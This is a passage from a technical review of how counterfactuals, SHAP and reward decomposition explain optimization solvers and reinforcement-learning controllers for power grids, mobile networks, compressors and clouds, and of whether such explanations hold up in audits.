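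Fritz and Bukhsh's first example has five generators, each able to produce 500 megawatts, and lines that can carry 240. The cheapest generator produces only 233.8 megawatts while more expensive ones run. Four lines are full, and the one between points 4 and 5 has the highest shadow price, which measures a limit's effect on total cost. Fritz and Bukhsh ask what would have brought the cheapest generator to at least 400 megawatts. The smallest change is an extra 50 megawatts of demand at one point, which relieves the line between points 1 and 4 but leaves the line between points 4 and 5 full. An auditor who ranks limits by shadow price can therefore blame the wrong one for a single generator's low output.

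Fritz and Bukhsh vary only demand in their tests and keep every limit fixed. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to know why today's schedule differs from yesterday's. But no change in demand would give the capped cluster 13 servers, so a search that varies only demand finds no explanation. The search must also be able to change the cap. Choosing what may change gives the operator much the same freedom as choosing a reference for SHAP, and an auditor should make that choice beforehand.

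Counterfactuals do not need shadow prices, so they can be used for on-or-off decisions. In a second example, an expensive generator covers the morning peak even though a cheaper one is available. If demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 megawatts lower, the cheaper generator could have run, and the schedule would have been very different from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. This shows that the decision depended on a limit on how fast the cheaper generator can increase its output.

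Such searches are slow, so Fritz and Bukhsh speed them up with records of past solutions. If a limit was always reached in the records, or never reached, the software assumes that this will continue. If the answer requires a combination of limits that is not in the records, the search can miss the smallest change or find no explanation when one exists. This matters because unusual events are the most likely to prompt an audit.

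Ties between optimal solutions also matter, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small numerical example. The example can be read as a choice among three machines that cost 1, 2 and 2 and supply 1, 3 and 2 units of capacity, when the operator needs 3 units. The best choice is the second machine alone. If the third supplied 3 units, it would be as good as the second. That is a weak counterfactual, because the solver might still have picked the second. If, in addition, the second supplied only 2 units, the third alone would be the best choice, which makes the counterfactual strong. The test of correct what-if answers requires a strong counterfactual, because a weak one doesn't establish what the controller would have done.

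Finding either kind of counterfactual can be extremely hard. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, including when only one constraint may change. Roughly, this means the problem would probably remain hard even with a tool that could instantly solve any ordinary integer problem. Their methods take up to a few hours on problems with 40 items.

Auditors often want to know only how the limit would have to change, which is a simpler question. The software tries new limits, starting with those closest to the current one. It solves the problem twice for each limit, once as usual and once requiring the expected result. If both solutions have the same objective value, the expected result is among the best solutions. To learn why the cluster did not run 15 servers, the software would try caps of 13 and 14, which fail, and then 15, which succeeds. Another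 run with the cap at 15 but exactly 15 servers forbidden gives a worse result, so no other server count ties with 15, and a cap of 15 would certainly have produced it.

*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) explores using a decision tree in place of the solver as a shortcut. Such shortcuts are hard to compare with slower methods because the field has no standard benchmarks, as Danach and colleagues found. The counterfactuals are weak, as the title indicates, and the tree may disagree with the solver about the changed case. An auditor can check for this by running the original solver once with the limit the tree suggests.

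## What attribution can show about a reinforcement-learning policy

An engineer can rerun a solver under a different limit because its objective and limits are written down. A control policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such specification. SHAP is attractive here because it only requires running the network on chosen inputs.

The engineer still has to choose which of a learned controller's numbers SHAP should explain. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), groups the options into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Explaining behaviour means showing why the controller took a particular action, explaining outcomes means showing why it obtained a particular return, and explaining predictions means showing why the controller or an observer expected a particular return.

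### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The inputs are the players in all three cases, but the function *v* changes. Let *x* be the current state and *a* the action taken:

- Behaviour: *v*(S) = E[ π(*a* | *X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ], where π(*a* | *X*) is the probability that the control policy takes action *a* in state *X*. The average covers the states that the controller visits and that match today's values in S.
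- Outcomes: *v*(S) is the average return from today's state if the controller knows only the inputs in S whenever it is in this state, and sees everything in every other state.
- Predictions: *v*(S) = E[ *V̂*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ], where *V̂* is an estimate of the return.

If the action is a quantity, such as a temperature setting, the average setting replaces the probability. The functions for behaviour and predictions use the conditional method described earlier, with the visited states as the past data. The function for outcomes differs because it requires working out what would happen after the controller acted on partial information.

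Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving vehicle that reads road signs. Each sign gives a direction and a distance to the destination. The first sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the second "left, 2 miles", and the vehicle follows both. At the first junction, turning left would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length. The first sign therefore determines which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels.

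To divide the credit between the sign's direction and distance, we need to know what the vehicle would do if it could read only one of them. Vehicle A uses only the direction and turns at random without it. Vehicle B also associates 10 miles with a right turn, so either one is enough for it to turn right.

| What the vehicle can read | A's chance of turning right | B's chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|
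| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For A, the direction adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so it gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For B, whichever comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. Both vehicles turn right with certainty, but their attributions differ because they would act differently with less information.

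A record of normal driving cannot distinguish A from B. On this route, "right" always comes with 10 miles, so the conditional method assigns 0.25 to each half of the sign for any control policy that makes these turns. If the vehicle is A, this method credits a distance that A never uses. The marginal method would also try a right arrow with 2 miles, and would assign 0.5 to the arrow and 0 to the distance for A. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method because a network's response to a sign that never occurs is hard to interpret, and because most trained networks use every input at least slightly. An auditor has reason to disagree, as with the two temperature sensors.

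An engineer also can't settle the matter by retraining the vehicle without the distance, because that would produce a different control policy. Entering zero for a missing distance doesn't work either, because the network wasn't trained to treat zero as "unknown".

To compare the three targets, suppose that every turn costs 1, reaching the destination earns 10, and a right turn at the second junction takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip. The return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. These are the attributions for B, with the direction first:

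| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (chance of the turn taken) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcomes (return obtained) | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Predictions (return expected) | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The sign adds nothing to the return at the first junction because both turns lead to 8. At the second, a vehicle guessing would get 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4, so the sign adds 5. For A, the direction would get all 5. The predictions start from 8.5, the average estimate over the two junctions. The first sign shows that the vehicle is still far away.

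At the first junction, the direction's SHAP value is therefore 0.25, 0 or −0.25, depending on the target being explained. All three values are correct, so a log entry has to include the target as well as the value.

### SHAP applied to a value function

Many reinforcement learning methods train a value function, which estimates the return from each state. One version, *Q*(*x*, *a*), estimates the return if the controller takes action *a* in state *x* and follows its policy afterwards. Engineers have run SHAP on such functions and presented the results as explanations of the controller. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a grid of four squares to show the problem with this approach.

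Squares 1 and 2 form the bottom row and squares 3 and 4 the top row, with the goal beyond the top row. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10. The best action is always to go north, which gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top. The controller observes its row and its column, and spends equal time in the four squares. To find the SHAP value of the row in square 1:

1. With neither input known, the estimate is (8 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 8.5.
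2. If the row becomes known first, only squares 1 and 2 remain and the estimate is 8, a change of −0.5.
3. If the column is already known, squares 1 and 3 remain and the estimate is 8.5. Learning the row then lowers it to 8, again a change of −0.5.
4. The average over both orders is −0.5.

But the controller goes north whatever it observes, and its return from square 1 is 8 whether or not it knows its row. The −0.5 shows only that someone predicting the return would lower their estimate after learning the row. Similarly, if a cooling controller always ran its fans at full speed, its value function might still fall in hot weather, and SHAP would then attribute the drop to temperature even though the controller ignored it.

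The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so the value function is 0 in every position and every square has a SHAP value of 0, even when the opponent has two in a row and the player must block. An explanation of the outcome gives the most credit to the opponent's two squares, because a player who couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

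When a controller picks its action by comparing *Q*-values, those values produce the decision, so Beechey and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that SHAP values for a value function have no relation to behaviour or performance. The mistake is to explain one *Q*-value alone. In the grid, a step sideways leads to a return of 7 from the bottom row and 8 from the top. A step north is better than a step sideways by exactly 1 in every square, so SHAP applied to this difference gives the row the correct value of 0.

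Applying SHAP directly to the action avoids the value function, but it can fail when actions are categories, because SHAP averages their numeric codes. Suppose a scheduler uses 0 for "leave the job", 1 for "move it to site A" and 2 for "move it to site B". If it leaves half the jobs and moves the other half to B, the average code is 1, which means site A. SVERL avoids this problem by explaining the probability of a named action.

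The probability of one action still doesn't show which action the policy might take instead. In another of the 2023 grids, the column raises the chance of the best action by more than the row does, yet the two contribute equally to the return. An auditor who saw only the attributions for the best action would miss that the column also raises the chance of the worst action.

### What a one-step attribution leaves out

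A controller's SHAP values are calculated against the states it meets, and its own actions affect those states. A lender's model differs because its scores don't determine who applies next. Suppose an engineer retrains the server controller, and the new version adds 5 servers for a surge instead of 4. Backlogs now occur on one day in ten instead of one day in two. Both versions add 2 servers for a backlog, but the marginal SHAP value of a backlog rises from 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 to 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the new version reacts more strongly to backlogs.

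A monthly summary that averages attributions can fail for a related reason. Beechey and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that each input's behaviour attributions for a given action average to zero over the states the controller visits. In the road example, the direction adds 0.25 to the chance of a right turn at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second. A dashboard showing this average would suggest that the sign didn't matter.

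Attributions for a single step also omit the controller's earlier actions. Suppose it shuts down three servers at 11:00 to save electricity, a backlog builds up, and at noon it starts two servers again. SHAP correctly attributes the noon decision to the backlog, but it doesn't show that the controller caused the backlog. *EDGE*, a method described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), addresses this by learning which time steps contributed to the final reward. The 2023 SVERL paper offers a global measure of an input's contribution to the return, calculated by hiding that input in every state. In one grid, it assigns 1.43 of the return to the column and 0.64 to the row. This could help an operator decide which sensor to maintain, but it wouldn't trace the backlog to the shutdown at 11:00.

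A policy may also choose an action for its later effects. If a controller cools a hall at six in the morning to avoid an afternoon power peak, SHAP can credit the time of day or the weather forecast, but neither attribution shows that the purpose was to avoid the peak.

SHAP values also don't show how the reward shaped a policy. Suppose two controllers were trained for the same building, one with a reward that counted electricity twice as heavily. Both observe temperature, load and price, and SHAP can divide their actions only among those inputs, so it can't identify the electricity weight as the reason they act differently. Nor can it identify causes in the training history, such as a month of faulty sensor data. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, cites a classification that separates methods for ranking inputs from those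 that trace behaviour to past experience or to parts of the learning problem.

Finally, many controllers score every action and choose the highest-scoring one, so a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Suppose "start a server" scores 5.01 and "wait" scores 5.00. With a slightly shorter queue, starting scores 4.99 and the controller waits. If the inputs don't interact, the queue's SHAP value for the score of starting a server differs by only 0.02 between the two cases, even though the controller makes opposite decisions. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, therefore explains the margin between the chosen action and the best permitted alternative, and treats a small margin as a sign of a close decision. An operator can log this margin with little effort. Here it would have been 0.01, so an auditor would know not to look for a major reason behind the choice.

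### Estimating the values for larger controllers

Calculating exact SVERL values requires going through every subset of inputs and every state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) introduced FastSVERL, which trains additional neural networks to estimate these values.

One network estimates the behaviour function *v*(S). The software replaces some inputs with an impossible value and trains the network to predict the controller's action probabilities from the rest. Many states look the same once those inputs are replaced, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the controller's action probabilities over those states, which is *v*(S). Unlike the controller, this network has been trained to treat the impossible value as a missing input.

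Explaining outcomes requires another network, because each pair of a state and a coalition would otherwise be a separate learning problem. This network learns to predict the return when the controller sees only the coalition's inputs in one chosen state and all inputs in every other state. A final network takes a state and outputs the SHAP values of all the inputs at once. It is trained to bring the sum of the values over each coalition S close to *v*(S) − *v*(∅), where ∅ is the coalition with no inputs. The software then spreads any remaining discrepancy evenly over the inputs.

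Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could also compute the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome SHAP values. This is a good result, but a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so the bound alone does not guarantee that two inputs with similar values are ranked correctly. Errors also accumulated across networks, so a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values. In a variant for behaviour, they replaced the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state at each training step. This halved total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

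The largest version of the game had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Training still settled after about 1.2 million updates for the behaviour function and 0.7 million for the SHAP values, about as many as with 24 inputs. But nobody can compute the exact values for a game this large. The small remaining training error shows only that the last network matches the first one's estimates, which could be wrong.

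Attribution is also harder when the controller keeps learning. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the controller, the error in the prediction values rose sharply as the controller improved, unless the explanation networks received at least ten updates for each controller update. The behaviour function was less accurate when learned from the controller's training history than from new data, even after a statistical correction for the change in behaviour. An auditor who arrives months later may have only the old data.

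Beechey and Şimşek leave continuous states for future work because stored experience covers them too thinly to estimate how often each state occurs. This matters for infrastructure, where temperature, power and queue length can take very many values. They also haven't tested whether the explanations help people or how the method performs in a deployed system. For an audit, the operator would have to store the explanation networks as well as the controller.

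### Testing explanations by experiment

A plausible account of an attribution can be wrong even when experts write it. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why a simulated taxi's *y* coordinate contributed more to its return than its *x* coordinate. They later found that they had swapped the two. In the 2025 paper they correct the mistake and say the original discussion considered only some of the coalitions but was not entirely wrong. They now advise treating any such account as a hypothesis to test.

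A saliency map is a heat map that marks the parts of an image with the most effect on a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used these maps to explain software that had learned to play video games. It found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty were proposed explanations of what the software had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

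Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps often light up around the tunnel, so observers had inferred that the software learns to aim at it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. In an editable version of the game, the researchers moved the bricks sideways and, in other tests, mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle. The bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel. After case studies with three types of map on *Breakout* and a second game, *Amidar*, they concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas but do not explain behaviour.

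Their method moves the bricks in the game itself, which then draws a valid picture. The maps typically blur or mask pixels, which can create images that the game would never show. Similarly, an engineer testing a cooling controller can heat the room in a simulator, so that humidity and fan power change along with the temperature reading, and see whether the controller has learned to handle a hot room.

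More recent work measures faithfulness with numbers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent. One removes the inputs with the largest attributions and records how much the output changes. Another checks whether the attributions add up to the difference in output, which any method with Shapley's efficiency property passes automatically. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), fidelity means the share of states in which a simplified copy of the policy chooses the same action as the original. An operator who reports "high faithfulness" should therefore say which test the explanation passed.

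Afifi proposes two demanding tests of the attributions for a learned planner that routes delivery vehicles among 50 customers, one stop at a time, under limits on capacity, distance and delivery times. The first, a deletion test, disturbs the inputs for the customers with the highest attributions and checks whether the planner changes its choice. The second repeats the deletion test on a copy of the planner with random weights. If the choice changes about as often for the random copy, the attributions don't depend on anything the planner learned.

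Afifi applied three attribution methods other than SHAP and found that they gave different results for which limits mattered. For one type of network, the plain gradient assigned about 60 per cent of the total attribution to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients assigned the largest share, over 40 per cent, to delivery times. Afifi sees this as a reason to use several criteria, not as a flaw in any one method. An auditor who wants to know whether a deadline determined the route would get a different answer from each method.

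How the planner handled limits also affected what could be explained. One version used a mask that let it select only permitted stops. In about a quarter of its steps, only one stop was permitted, so ranking inputs by their effect on the network's preferences could not explain the choice. A second version could select forbidden stops during training but was penalized for them. It could sometimes show what small change would have made a forbidden stop permissible, which the masked planners failed to do even when Afifi gave them forbidden stops to consider. Its routes were about one percentage point worse than the masked version's, measured against the best known solutions.

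SHAP had mixed results in a recent test on language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 features, which are patterns of activity inside a model. The researchers changed each feature's strength and compared the effect with the feature's SHAP value. For linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the features, SHAP values correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.256) but not significantly with its direction (−0.054). The probes' own weights had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. For small neural networks, SHAP values again correlated modestly with size (0.279) but not significantly with direction. These figures don't transfer directly to a cooling controller, but they fit the theoretical warning against inferring direction from the sign of a SHAP value, and they show that the problem also occurs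 outside examples built to expose it.

### Rewards as reasons

Reward decomposition is another way to explain a learned controller. It divides the reward into named parts, such as electricity and response time, and estimates the future return from each part separately. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows users these estimates as a set of bars for each action.

This division applies to the earlier example of a controller that starts two servers to clear a queue, with the later reward discounted to 2.7.

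| Action | Electricity | Response time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start two servers | −2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller started the servers because it assigned a value of 2.7 to the shorter wait and −2 to the electricity. SHAP could attribute the decision only to the long queue. The decomposition also makes the designer's weights visible. If the reward had counted electricity twice as heavily and the controller's later behaviour had stayed the same, the total would have been −1.3 and doing nothing would have been the better choice.

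*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes how to build such a controller. The controller learns a separate *Q*-function for each part of the reward and chooses its action using their sum. The functions can share most of one neural network. Other researchers originally developed this design to make learning more efficient, and when tested in a simulated driving task, it learned about as well as an undivided controller.

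An engineer can explain why the controller preferred one action to another by subtracting the two actions' estimates for each part of the reward. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for a video game in which the software moved left instead of moving left and firing. The difference was 0.396 in favour of the chosen action for the part of the reward connected with a gopher, and 0.047 against it for the part connected with the ground, so the gopher accounts for the preference. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) proposes reward decomposition for a task closer to infrastructure, adjusting video encoding for virtual and augmented reality.

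A controller that takes the action with the highest total uses these numbers to decide, but it does not use SHAP values. An auditor can add up the logged parts and confirm that the chosen action had the highest total. She can also compare the predicted 2.7 with the response times that followed, but a fair comparison requires many decisions because each estimate is an average.

However, the designer normally has to divide the reward before training starts, so an operator who bought a finished controller may not have the parts. Many controllers also use a separate network to choose actions, and for them the decomposed estimates only describe the consequences of that network's choices. The estimates don't identify the inputs behind them, so an auditor who suspects a faulty sensor still has to change its reading and run the controller again. A power cap appears among the parts only if the designer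 made it a penalty in the reward.

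## SHAP tested on network, power and industrial controllers

Researchers have also applied SHAP and related methods to learned controllers for mobile networks, factories, clouds and power grids, mostly in simulation. They usually judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to an engineer, which is a weak check, as the taxi's swapped coordinates showed. A stronger study would alter the inputs to see whether the action changes as the attributions suggest, plant a known fault to see whether the explanation exposes it, or measure whether operators make better decisions. To be useful for an audit, it would also report which rules limited the controller's choices.

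### A mobile network controller with compressed inputs

*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studied controllers for Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable parts that software can adjust while they run. The controller divides a base station's capacity among three slices, which are virtual networks for different kinds of traffic: broadband, simple connected devices, and services that cannot tolerate delay. For each slice, it assigns 0 to 50 radio blocks and chooses one of three procedures for sharing them among users.

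For each slice, the base station reports ten readings each of the data rate, the packets sent and the data still waiting. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data, reduces these 90 readings to nine numbers, and the controller receives only those nine.

Fiandrino and colleagues applied SHAP to the controller's actions, but it could divide the credit only among the nine compressed numbers. They found it "extremely precise" in identifying the most important one, but an operator can't look up any of the nine on a dashboard. They don't report altering the numbers to check the ranking, and their description of the method doesn't specify a reference. Their printed formula also differs from Shapley's because it compares the action for each coalition with the action for the full set of inputs, instead of adding one input at a time. An auditor would therefore have to consult their published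 code.

The autoencoder is less of an obstacle than they suggest. An engineer could treat the autoencoder and the controller as one model and group the ten readings of each quantity in each slice into one player. That would again give nine players, but each would have a name operators recognise, such as the broadband data rate.

SHAP was also slow, taking 26 hours on the graphics processors tested to explain 30 minutes of operation with four or more users. Controllers of this kind act every 10 milliseconds to one second, and explanations in Open RAN must match the speed of the control loop, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026). An auditor who arrives months later can wait longer, but would still struggle if every half hour of operation took more than a day to explain. However, the 26 hours apply to one implementation, and SHAP might have run much faster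 with a smaller reference or different software. Nine inputs form only 512 coalitions, so with a single reference the software would need 512 runs of the network per decision.

Fiandrino and colleagues also tried to imitate the controllers with groups of decision trees. Across six configurations, the trees correctly predicted between 18.74 and 58.52 per cent of the actions, too few to explain the controllers.

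Their own method builds a graph in which each node is an action the controller has taken, together with the data rates, packet counts and amounts of waiting data that the software observed afterwards. An arrow connects two actions taken in succession, so this is not a causal graph. The software sorts these transitions by whether the radio blocks, the sharing procedure, both or neither changed. It then fits a decision tree that links each kind of transition to changes in the network. For the controller that favours throughput, changing only the sharing procedure went with a steady data rate, while changing only the radio blocks went with a lower one. Building and analysing the graph took 2.3 seconds on average.

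These summaries are easier to read than SHAP values for compressed numbers, but they describe what usually followed an action, not which inputs led to it. Fiandrino and colleagues interpret the pattern as the controller's reason for changing the radio blocks, but worse radio conditions could have both lowered the data rate and prompted the change.

The graph helped to improve performance. When the recorded results of a proposed action were worse than the recent average, the software could substitute an action that had done better after the same previous action. On Colosseum, a radio network emulator, this raised the median data rate by 4 per cent and the tail of the distribution by 10 per cent. The gain shows that the graph can predict results well enough to be useful, but not that its explanations help people. The software can save the state, action and explanation together, which helps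 an auditor trace these substitutions.

### Compressed air and a sensible response

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues checked their explanations more thoroughly. They trained a controller for three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory. It sets each compressor's output based on the air pressure, each compressor's current level and a forecast of demand over the next 5 to 25 seconds. On one representative day of recorded demand, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's existing controller and kept the pressure below the 8-bar limit.

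The researchers computed SHAP values for 120 states against a reference of 1,024 randomly sampled states. Pressure ranked first in every configuration, usually followed by the forecast for the next five seconds. They also held the pressure at each of five levels between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and varied the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the controller raised its output as the forecast rose, with jumps where another compressor appeared to start. This test confirms that the controller responds in a physically sensible way, but it doesn't depend on SHAP values.

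Gradients averaged over 800 random states gave mostly the same ranking as SHAP. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, though, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradients reversed that order. The paper doesn't determine which ranking was right.

Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to the sum of the compressor settings, which may also have affected the ranking because the sum doesn't show how the controller divides the work among the compressors. Suppose a high level on compressor 1 makes the controller lower that compressor's setting by 0.3 and raise another's by 0.3. The sum stays the same, so this effect adds nothing to the SHAP value. Their finding that compressor levels play a minor role therefore applies only to the sum of the settings.

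The controller's rules were penalties in its reward. The researchers concluded from large negative SHAP values at high pressure that the controller had learned the pressure limit. But compressing air takes more energy at higher pressure, so learning to save electricity could produce the same values. The reward also penalized switching the fixed-speed compressor on and off too often. How much switching was still allowed was not an input, so SHAP could not measure its effect on the controller's decisions.

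When a controller had been trained for only five rounds, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 first. Bezold and colleagues called this ranking incorrect and concluded that attributions are meaningful only once a controller has learned plausible behaviour. But the badly trained controller may have depended most on that compressor, in which case SHAP described it correctly. Auditors often investigate a controller because it behaves badly, so they can't dismiss an attribution for looking implausible.

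### Removing an input from a cloud controller

*Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) used Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP, so it is only indirect evidence about SHAP. The simulated controller receives seven measurements: the share of virtual machines in use, two measures each of processor and memory load, and two measures of waiting jobs. It can add or remove a small, medium or large virtual machine, or do nothing. The reward includes the cost of the machines and a penalty for delays.

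In one case, the controller removed a large machine even though the processors were busy, jobs were waiting and few machines were running. The two measures of processor load received the largest attributions. Małota and colleagues judged the removal a mistake, which was already clear from the inputs and the action. The attributions give an engineer a place to start looking, but they explained only the estimated return of the chosen action, which can mislead when nobody compares it with the estimated returns of the alternatives. The researchers don't report testing the explanation by lowering the processor readings and running the controller again.

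They had a clearer success with another version of the controller, which relied mainly on the share of machines in use and hardly at all on the measure of recently waiting jobs. When they removed that measure and retrained the controller, its performance was comparable and the other attributions were nearly identical. This is useful to engineers because a controller with fewer inputs is simpler and may train faster. It doesn't prove that the original controller didn't use the measure, since the retrained one could have relied on the other measure of waiting jobs instead. An auditor would have to change that measure's value in the original controller to find out.

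Attributions also helped the researchers follow a controller's training. At first the attributions were spread over many inputs and past time steps, but by the end of training they had concentrated on three inputs and the three most recent steps. Małota and colleagues suggest giving the controller a shorter history, which would make the network smaller.

### Power grids and their limits

*Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addressed the fast decisions that keep a grid stable after a fault. Beechey and Şimşek cite a 2020 conference version whose title includes "a SHAP method". In *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Chen and colleagues instead extracted a decision tree from an emergency controller.

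Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ranked the inputs of a controller that takes corrective action on a grid with 36 connection points. They claim the ranking improves transparency and reliability. It may improve transparency, but a post-hoc explanation doesn't change the controller's decisions, so it can make them more reliable only if someone uses it to correct the controller.

Grid decisions also depend on many limits. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists thermal limits on lines, voltage limits and the N-1 security criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. According to the paper, human operators must be able to audit a controller's recommendations. To do that, they would need to know which of these limits were binding, as well as any ranking of inputs.

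### Checking proposals against executed actions

Among the 2026 studies, *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an audit. It simulated Open RAN slicing with recorded mobile traffic and three learned controllers, one for each cluster of traffic. Each controller has ten inputs, including current measurements, a forecast of service quality and a risk score. It can keep its resources unchanged or change them by 10 per cent, with or without switching the sharing procedure.

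A separate program called an arbiter then reviews the proposed action. If the forecast quality is too low or the risk score too high, a rule forbids any cut in resources. The arbiter removes any forbidden actions from the controller's three most favoured and scores the rest using a one-step prediction, the controller's preference and recent forecast accuracy. It replaces the proposed action if that action is forbidden or if another scores at least 0.015 higher.

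Eftekhari and colleagues applied SHAP to 1,500 proposed actions. The risk score had the largest average absolute SHAP value (0.187), followed by the forecast (0.146), a setting that affects how much data each radio signal carries (0.098), and the number of radio blocks granted (0.076). But the software calculates the risk score from the signal setting and the number of blocks, so the three inputs overlap. An operator who wanted to know how much the setting and the number of blocks mattered would do better to group all three inputs and calculate one SHAP value for them.

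The researchers then randomised the controllers' weights and recomputed the rankings. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.80, 0.72 and 0.83 for the three controllers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. SHAP therefore ranked the inputs in much the same order even after randomisation had disrupted what the networks had learned. This may be because an input that varies widely moves the output of almost any network. Eftekhari and colleagues therefore treat their SHAP values only as a description of the proposals. In the compressed-air study, by contrast, the ranking changed considerably with training, so operators would have to run this check on their own controllers.

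In another test, shuffling the forecasts reduced the share of cases that recovered from a risky state within ten steps from 95.3 to 92.5 per cent. This shows that the forecast has some effect on the whole system's results, but it doesn't test how SHAP ranked the inputs to a proposal.

The arbiter changed the proposed action in 33,911 of 150,000 decisions, or 22.61 per cent. In those cases, a SHAP explanation of the proposal would describe an action that the system never executed. In risky states, the controllers proposed a forbidden action 16.79 per cent of the time, but the system never executed one. The arbiter records its reason for each change, so an auditor can see when the rule blocked a proposal. To establish that the rule changed the outcome, she would have to run the arbiter again without it, since the arbiter might have chosen another action anyway.

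In the same simulation, a hand-written procedure with four conditions led to recovery in 97.57 per cent of cases, compared with 90.56 per cent for the whole learned system. The procedure's thresholds closely matched the simulator, so Eftekhari and colleagues don't draw general conclusions from the comparison. Even so, an auditor could reasonably ask the operator to justify using a controller that is harder to explain.

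### Useful for debugging, untested for audit

| Study | Output explained | How researchers checked the attributions | Effect of rules on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiandrino and colleagues | Proposed action | No alteration of inputs reported | Not reported |
| Bezold and colleagues | Sum of compressor settings | Input sweeps and comparison with gradients | Not reported |
| Małota and colleagues (Integrated Gradients) | Estimated return or probability of the chosen action | Retraining without one input | Not reported |
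| Eftekhari and colleagues | Proposed action | Randomised weights | Logged separately from SHAP |

These results support using attributions for debugging, where engineers can test a suggestion before relying on it. They can remove an input that looks unnecessary and measure performance, or vary a reading in a simulator when the controller's response to it looks wrong. For this use, SHAP only has to lead to good experiments often enough to justify the computing time.

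An audit finding requires more than these four studies provide. None of them planted a known fault or tested whether operators made better decisions with the explanations. In *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of explanation methods for network slicing, Guo, Zhong and colleagues recommend measuring how often the change named in an explanation reverses the action, how long operators take over a task, and how many more errors they detect. They also warn that post-hoc explanations are typically plausible but do not guarantee that an action satisfies hard limits.

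A trial with operators would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant stuck sensors and mistyped limits in recorded incidents, give every operator the same logs, and give half the operators SHAP values as well. They could compare how many faults each group found and how often it blamed the wrong component. Some incidents should include a binding rule, because a chart of input attributions might distract operators from it.

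A high fidelity score would not replace such a trial. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of predictive models for energy systems, measures fidelity by how closely the SHAP values add up to the model's output. KernelSHAP gets a perfect score by design, even if its individual values are poor. The study's stability test is more informative. It recomputes the SHAP values after slightly changing the inputs, and the energy network's values proved highly sensitive. If a controller's SHAP values were equally sensitive, ordinary sensor noise could change which input an auditor blamed.

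No study appears to have tested SHAP in a real audit of an infrastructure controller. The closest evidence comes from a simulated network, where Eftekhari and colleagues relied on logs of proposed and executed actions to establish what the system had done.

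## What a causal graph adds

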